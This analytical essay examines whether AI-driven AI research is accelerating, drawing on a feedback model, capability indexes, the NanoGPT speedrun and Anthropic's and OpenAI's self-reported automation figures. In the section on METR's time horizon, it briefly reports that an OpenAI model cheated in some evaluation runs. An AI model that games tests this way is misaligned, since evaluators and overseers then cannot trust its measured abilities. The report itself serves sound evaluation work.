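Amdahl's law describes a single improvement. A lab that halves the length of its research cycle moves twice as fast from then on, but it doesn't keep getting faster. Research keeps accelerating only if better models speed up the work that produces even better models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this feedback would have to be to sustain the acceleration.

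They ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the lab never added another researcher or chip. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. Past discoveries also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if

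*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new discoveries rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and the AI's capability stays the same. *b* is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new discoveries, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability, both measured the same way. Because *b* and *c* multiply, the loop through AI is weak if either is small.

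If the total is 0.8, the percentage growth rate falls by about 13% each time efficiency doubles, and progress gradually fades. If the total is 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues note that *a* alone has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so the loop through AI would have to make up the difference for the total to reach 1.

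They quantify the condition using recent history. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental compute that labs put into research. Keeping up the same pace has therefore taken three times the effort each year. For progress to sustain itself, each tripling of efficiency would have to improve AI models enough to triple research effort without new people or chips. They estimate that a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 ECI points, so each point would have to add roughly 15% to research effort.

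The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little to speed up engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each tripling of efficiency would multiply research effort by 1.9, but the condition requires 3. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate their own gains and staff time is only one input to research.

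The 15% threshold is itself uncertain. It depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. Keeping their other numbers fixed gives these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5x | 18% |
| 3x (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5x | 13% |
| 10x | 7% |

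With the highest estimate, the threshold drops below 9%, and a real fourfold gain would already be enough for self-sustaining progress. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than 3x a year, each unit of effort has produced less than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile.

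It also relies on an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. A new model that doubled research effort while scoring only four points higher than the last one would pass the 15% mark.

Crossing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the feedback can weaken again. The lab may run short of chips for experiments or of good training data. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast, so a burst of progress on it would soon end. Other improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them.

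AI agents may also run out of ideas sooner than people. In a test on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible, agents found cheap improvements at first but almost none once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for longer. The result comes from one run on one narrow problem. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in 2026.

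The loop could also improve only the skills that AI research needs, such as writing fast code. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in everything at once. Outsiders would find it harder to notice, because a lab's models could improve quickly at AI research while doing little for the wider economy.

In a different feedback loop, better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to produce better models. This loop is already operating, and outsiders can follow much of it in company accounts. They are more likely to miss an acceleration that comes from software.

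### Why experts disagree

Toner and colleagues held a closed-door workshop in 2025, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. They found that participants often talked past each other because they expected automation to unfold in different ways.

In the most dramatic scenario, AI gives researchers a small boost at first, perhaps 20%, which later grows to 10x, 100x and 1,000x as AI takes over more tasks. In another, AI also does more and more of the research, but each further improvement requires so much extra work that progress levels off. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the difference between these scenarios is whether the total is above or below 1.

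Other experts doubt that AI will take over the whole process. Some expect it to write code and run experiments but struggle to devise new research programmes or operate data centres. Those steps would then limit the overall speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. Others expect people to keep discovering new kinds of work that are necessary for progress but that AI can't yet do. Research could then become very fast with humans still central to it.

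Workshop participants doubted that new data could settle the matter in advance, since each side can explain away awkward evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a lack of general intelligence, while someone expecting rapid progress blames poor software tools and predicts a sudden improvement once they are fixed. When AI takes over more research tasks, the person expecting rapid progress sees momentum, while the sceptic replies that those were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and checkable answers, and that the hard ones are still to come. If nobody has seen a bottleneck, there may be none, or research may not have reached it yet.

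Participants also disagreed about what a fully automated lab would mean for everyone else. Some thought that an AI able to do AI research would be good at almost anything. Others pointed out that in many fields even the best experts need slow trial and error in the physical world, and that models may need a lot of new data for each task. If the second group is right, large effects outside the labs would lag behind automation inside them, giving governments time to respond.

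The workshop was probably too pessimistic about evidence. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the workshop and co-wrote its report, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's findings at Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress in the short term, even though the data can't show whether progress will later explode or level off. Despite their doubts, the workshop's participants wanted better indicators and broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

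### Whether a few labs are easier to check

Stix and colleagues expect the leading lab to pull further ahead as its AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues' condition suggests when that would happen. If two labs have the same staff and chips but one is slightly ahead, the leader grows faster and widens its lead when the total is above 1. When the total is below 1, the other lab gradually catches up, and does so sooner if it can learn from the leader's published work. The current estimate therefore gives no strong reason to expect one lab to pull far ahead of the rest unless it has more chips or better researchers.

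The field is already fairly concentrated, and some people see an advantage in that because inspecting each lab takes a lot of work. METR spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic, so the same team would need just over a year to inspect five labs one after another, and more than ten years to inspect fifty.

A small group may also find it easier to agree on limits. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. But supporting a call is easy, and each company still has to trust the others to slow down. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed the idea. A deal among American labs would also leave out Chinese developers, some of which are only months behind.

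A handful of companies can also talk to officials informally, and some workshop participants with government experience praised the labs' willingness to do this. They worried that strict disclosure laws would give company lawyers more control over what the labs share, and that the required information would soon be outdated. Yet Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of research automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and that companies may choose figures that attract investors. Informal talks can inform officials, but other people can't check what the officials were told.

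The case against concentration is that it leaves few people able to check the labs' work. An inspector needs to understand frontier research and may need a lot of compute to repeat an experiment, but most of the people with that expertise and most of the suitable chips are inside the labs. Rival labs have the expertise but also a stake in the result. Stix and colleagues add that a lab might restrict its best system to a small team or its senior managers, in which case most of its own employees couldn't raise the alarm.

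Competition between the labs gives each of them a motive to hide its methods and leaves few independent experts who could judge them. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the missing details would give others a roadmap for going faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason may well be sound, but the details that would help a competitor are often the ones an outside checker needs.

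Concentration makes inspection easier, but it doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a lab or publish what they find. If they had both rights, having few labs would be an advantage. At present the objection is stronger, because METR could enter Anthropic and publish its findings only on Anthropic's terms.

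## What public benchmarks and released models reveal

An outsider can estimate the pace of AI progress by running each new release on the same benchmarks, picking out the models that beat all earlier ones, and plotting their scores against their release dates. If the line through those points gets steeper, progress has sped up. The method works fairly well for changes that last a year or more, and much less well for a change that began last month.

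### From test scores to a rate of progress

Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so tracking progress for longer requires a score that combines several benchmarks, such as its Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

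Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the statistics behind a similar index that covers only mathematics. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time. A model five units above the difficulty succeeds 99.3% of the time, and one six units above succeeds 99.8% of the time. On a hundred such questions, the last two models would probably both get 99 or 100 right, although they differ in ability by as much as the first two. An index therefore becomes less precise for the strongest models unless somebody keeps adding harder tests.

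Critics also question what a point on the scale means. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee. A straight line on the index is therefore poor evidence that models become more useful at a constant rate. A bend in the line is stronger evidence of a change in pace if other measures bend at about the same time.

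### Faster since 2024, then steady

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

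Epoch tested this more carefully in an April 2026 report. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked which best predicted the models that came later. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that labs have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could easily go undetected. The three measures that did show a speed-up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

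With data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The models that set records show little sign of a further speed-up within the reasoning era:

| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

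The choice of end points affects the rates slightly. Ending the second period with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 would give a rate of 16.5 points a year, and no model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 during the summer. A rate of about 14 to 16 points a year describes the whole period well.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra leading its index in November. The September trend, extended to mid-November, reaches about 168. Epoch's 90% range for a new record-setting model runs from about 165 to 174, which is as wide as eight months of progress. Epoch changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so a fair comparison with the older trend requires recalculating the older scores with the new method.

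The width of Epoch's range limits how soon outsiders could notice a change in pace. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, new models would pull away from the old line by 14 points a year. The top of the range in late 2026 is 5 or 6 points above that line, so a typical record-setting model would reach it after four or five months. Outsiders would see that model only after the usual delay before release.

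### The ceiling on METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon should be a useful check on the ECI, but its tasks are too short for the best models. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails many of the tasks. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the longest task at 30 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

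Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was already close to that limit, with a horizon of about 14 hours by the figure Todd used. He extrapolated that its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, would have a horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task METR had. Requiring a higher success rate keeps the measure usable for longer. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 1 hour and Mythos Preview was expected to have one of 6 hours, both well within the range of the tasks.

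Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and at over 270 hours if they count as successes. The low figure would put Sol behind Opus 4.6, and the high one is nine times the length of the longest task. If horizons double every four months, the two figures are about a year and a half of progress apart.

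In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the design of METR's benchmark was never adequate for tracking AI capability. Even if the design is sound, adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. Timing ten people on a 200-hour task would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of one person's work, and the task might soon become too easy for new models.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

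Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, it looked like six months of progress in two. Epoch had not scored the model, but an outside estimate converted Anthropic's result to about 161 on Epoch's scale, and Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. Epoch's trend for that week was 159.6, with a range from 156.7 to 164.2, so that estimate put Mythos Preview about a month ahead of the trend and well within the normal scatter.

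As a reader pointed out under Todd's article, both verdicts use the same data from Anthropic. They differ mainly in what they compare Mythos Preview with. Epoch gives Opus 4.6 a score of 155, so Mythos Preview's 161 was a gain of 6 points in two months, or about five months of progress at the industry's usual rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 158.6, only 2.4 points below Mythos Preview.

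The converted score also came from Anthropic's tests, so the different benchmarks that some people blamed can't explain why the April verdicts differed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the model's technical report, explains that Anthropic's index covers hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and that few results connect it to Epoch's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, while mathematics matters more at the top of Epoch's. This difference could well matter once Epoch tests a model itself.

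The size of the jump was also uncertain. Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less precise. Anthropic measured acceleration by choosing an earlier model as a breakpoint and dividing the slope of progress after it by the slope before. The ratio was 1.86 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

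If the jump was real, a bigger training run could explain it. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd suggested it was about five times as large. Anthropic would then have gotten some future gains early, through an increase in spending that it couldn't keep repeating. But price is weak evidence of size, since a company short of chips may charge more for the same model.

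Todd also considered two kinds of lasting acceleration. Models might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that make each further increase in task length easier. Or AI tools might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He doubted the second because he estimated that the tools had sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic likewise credited the gains it could identify to human research. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke (or Anthropic catching up) and a large training run, but he did not rule out the others.

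He proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also scored above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, in late April, scored 1.6 points above Epoch's line, and Claude Fable 5, in June, scored 0.5 above it. These gaps are slightly understated because both scores were used to fit the line. Even so, they give no sign that the whole industry had moved to a faster trend.

Anthropic's own releases, unlike the industry's, improved faster after Opus 4.5. Its best released model gained 11 points a year on Epoch's index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 that November, then 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Some of this was catching up, since Opus 4.5 had been about 4 points below the industry's trend line. Ending the calculation at Opus 5, which was released in July and scored slightly lower than Fable 5, gives a rate of 17 or 18. METR's later inspection, which also drew on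 unreleased models, found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The people who saw an acceleration at Anthropic in April were therefore probably right, even though the industry's trend was steady, as others had observed.

### A public contest as a test of AI's contribution

A rate of progress doesn't show how much of the work AI did. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, offers more direct evidence of that. Contestants train on eight H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model predicts unseen text to a set standard. Every record comes with its code and a description of the idea behind it.

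METR (2026) examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, in which 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. It rated each idea by how original it was and by whether the contributor had invented it, adapted it or taken it directly from elsewhere. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. (These factors multiply, so together they give roughly the total.)

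Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. None of their ideas was deep by METR's standards, although one agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the sample is small and recent human entries looked similar. Shallow and moderate ideas produced 21 of the 31-fold speed-up, so an agent that never had a deep idea could still contribute a great deal.

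The contest gives a limited view of AI research because it shows only successful ideas, and tricks that help a small model may not help a large one. The four records also don't show how much a person steered the agent or how much compute the agent used. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives more detail about compute. The company let two coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest scored by training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, the best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. This is the company's own account, and METR (2026) cautions that such reports favor successes.

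According to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the five records credited to AI by August 2026 together made up a fairly small share of the progress. Records had been coming regularly since September 2025, after eight slow months, and METR thought undisclosed AI use by contestants might be part of the reason.

Public credits can badly understate AI's role in finding security vulnerabilities. In 2026 Microsoft was reporting vulnerabilities in its software at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of the reports mentioned AI. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from 6 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Microsoft's extra reports may have come from people using AI without disclosing it or from something else, and the credits are not enough to determine which.

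The same survey found no clear acceleration in seven public records of algorithmic improvements, including the speedrun. METR called this a puzzle, since AI had improved several such algorithms in individual demonstrations. One possible reason is that labs gain by keeping cheaper training methods private, whereas people who find a security flaw usually have to report it before anyone can fix it. Public records are therefore likely to be least complete for the discoveries that matter most to AI research.

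### Why outsiders can miss a change of pace

Saturated tests are the easiest problem to fix, because anyone with the money and expertise can write harder ones. Saturation is also a problem for the labs, as Anthropic's difficulty in scoring Mythos Preview showed.

Delayed release is harder for outsiders to overcome. Epoch's September data contain no score for Mythos Preview, although by the outside estimate it would have held the record when Anthropic announced it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with a similar score, 16 days after that announcement, so the public record didn't stay behind for long. Competition can limit how far the public record falls behind, but only while at least one leading lab keeps releasing its best work. If every lab held models back for longer, outsiders could miss a faster pace of progress, as in the earlier example of a growing delay.

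Companies can also release a model with some of its abilities restricted. METR notes that Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help with frontier model development, so outsiders testing that skill might get worse results than Anthropic's staff would. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

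Even if labs released every model immediately, outsiders could still underestimate what labs can do with them, because labs can use much more compute to run them. An outsider may give a model five attempts at a task, while a lab can run thousands of agents for weeks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a research problem on each attempt, and a computer can check the answer. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, with five attempts and 99.5% with 50. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a crucial idea may fail all 50 in the same way.

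Nobody outside the labs knows how far large budgets can take AI research. In April 2026, METR found no public evidence of agents running at scale on a contest like the speedrun. In its later experiment, agents working alone ran out of easy improvements, but The Decoder points out that researchers normally use AI as a tool. A lab could give its agents ten times as much compute and speed up its research considerably without changing the public benchmark scores of the model they run on.

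## What the developers report about themselves

A lab can check its own records to see how many agents its researchers run and how often those agents succeed, rather than estimating. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures from their records. These figures are the most direct public evidence on the automation of AI research, but the companies choose what to count, and in several cases their own models do the rating.

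### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. The figure is conservative because the tracing is incomplete and other programs generated some of the remaining lines automatically.

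Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code if scripts and experimental code are included. That estimate became the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, although only the lower figure was measured. Whether scripts are counted matters for research, because researchers often write a script for one experiment and never merge it into production. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that OpenAI's models were writing or co-writing a similar share of its code. "Co-writing" is a looser standard, which could include code that people mostly wrote themselves.

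A share can't rise above 100%, so this series will soon stop showing improvement. Anthropic's other series on code, which tracks output per person, has no such limit. Output per person stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024.

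Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A salesperson who merges one small fix therefore lowers the average for a year. If such people stopped contributing, the average would rise even if nobody worked faster. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes benefit customers but may do little to improve the next model.

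### Tests of Claude's research skills

Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up a small model's training code is the most clearly scored of these series. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code wasted about 98% of its running time. Code that engineers have already tuned for a large training run has much less waste to remove, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started from the same code. The human comparison stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show how much a person could speed up the code in a week.

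Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared that suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

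Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

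A Claude judge also rates everyday coding sessions, counting a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Users can't correct errors they haven't noticed, so the real success rate may be lower. Changes in the work people give Claude can also affect the rate.

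### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that currently matter most. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

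Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The overlap between the two figures is easy to miss in press reports. For example, Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and also collaborates on about 90%.

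An index of this kind can rise quickly while the model improves slowly. Suppose Claude does 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, and "most" means more than half. The share of tasks where Claude does most of the work would jump from 0% to 100%, although its contribution grew by only ten percentage points. Real tasks vary, so the real index won't jump like that, but a rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much as before.

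Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records. These records probably capture coding and debugging better than a conversation in which two researchers decide to abandon a project. If people do most of the work that leaves no record, the index overstates Claude's share. The result also depends on how much weight each task gets, since a thousand routine checks may matter less than one decision to start a large training run.

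Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants other labs to publish similar measurements. The company acknowledged that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Switching to a new rating model could change the score even if the research hadn't changed.

### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows people to help. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to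 eight hours. The claim could therefore be true even if the system often fails without help.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than 1 before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents and is weak evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

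A second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* followed in November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the new usage figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The September figure, 3.1, was per day of human work. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so use grew about 2.6-fold from August to October. Without this adjustment, the growth would appear to be 1.8-fold.

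Spending on agents rose too. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. OpenAI calculates this from the prices it charges outside developers, so switching to a more expensive model raises the figure even if the agents do no more work. Willison (2026) noticed that spending began to climb steeply in late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

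Success rates are closer to what outsiders want to know. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. From March to October, the share completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely between kinds of work. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT lists some of them:

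| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. If 30% of delegated tasks are monitoring and 70% are writing code for those systems, agents complete 41% of all the tasks at the rates in the table. If the mix changes to 60% monitoring and 40% code, they complete 57%, although they haven't improved at either job. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

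People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights.

More activity also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had also acquired much more compute. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better measure of results. Its best models had gained 16.4 points a year on that index since August 2025, according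 to iXBT, while Epoch's estimate for the industry since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different periods. But much of the growth in agent use is too recent to have had its full effect on finished models.

The September report also showed how easily a lab can move compute between projects. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because early tests suggested dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed chips went to other models, so the total hardly changed. A pause on one model may therefore slow a lab down much less than outsiders would expect.

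### Google and the problem of comparing labs

Google DeepMind published a chart of its agents' success rates with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Naam has also mentioned strong claims about self-improving AI by the Chinese company Alibaba, but in September he saw no clear evidence yet that AI could improve itself with that much autonomy.

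The main series differ in almost every respect that would matter for a comparison:

| Series | What it counts | Who or what rates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude's share of code | Lines merged into production | Tracing software | Scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic: code per contributor | Lines merged per person per day | A simple count | Quality, and all work except code |
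| Anthropic: research Claude leads | Share of work at AL4 | Ratings based on internal records | Work that leaves no record |
| Anthropic: training-code test | Speed compared with the original code | A timer and correctness checks | Choosing what to work on |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays | Hours that agents run | A simple count | Whether the work succeeded |
| OpenAI: unaided success | Share of delegated tasks completed | An AI classifier | Tasks that people keep, and unclear outcomes |
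| Google: unaided success | Length of task at 80% success | Google | Any change over time |

Adding the figures together would count the same work several times. If an engineer asks Claude to fix a crash and approves the result, that one job can increase Claude's share of the code, the code per contributor and the share of research that Claude leads.

Comparing the two companies is also unreliable, because Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its AI research, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate. At that success rate, agents would complete under 5% of all tasks of that length without help if researchers delegated a tenth of them, and 41% if they delegated nine-tenths.

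Counts of agents are also hard to compare. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays equal about two agents per researcher running around the clock. To compare these, an outsider would need to know how many people use Anthropic's platform and whether both companies count agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish.

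### From eight times the code to a doubled researcher

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. He also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

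The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. If *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, then

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*).

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result depends heavily on *β*, which Kwa set to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the uplift would be 2, and if they spent a fifth, about 1.5.

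The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. They might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning. Or they might be substitutes, so that a researcher can make up for less thinking by writing code to try more things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low for complements and high for substitutes. Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise in code would imply at different values:

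| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends little on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers move their time away from coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which leaves them much more time for everything else. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when the rise in code is close to 7.4-fold, and Anthropic's figure is near that.

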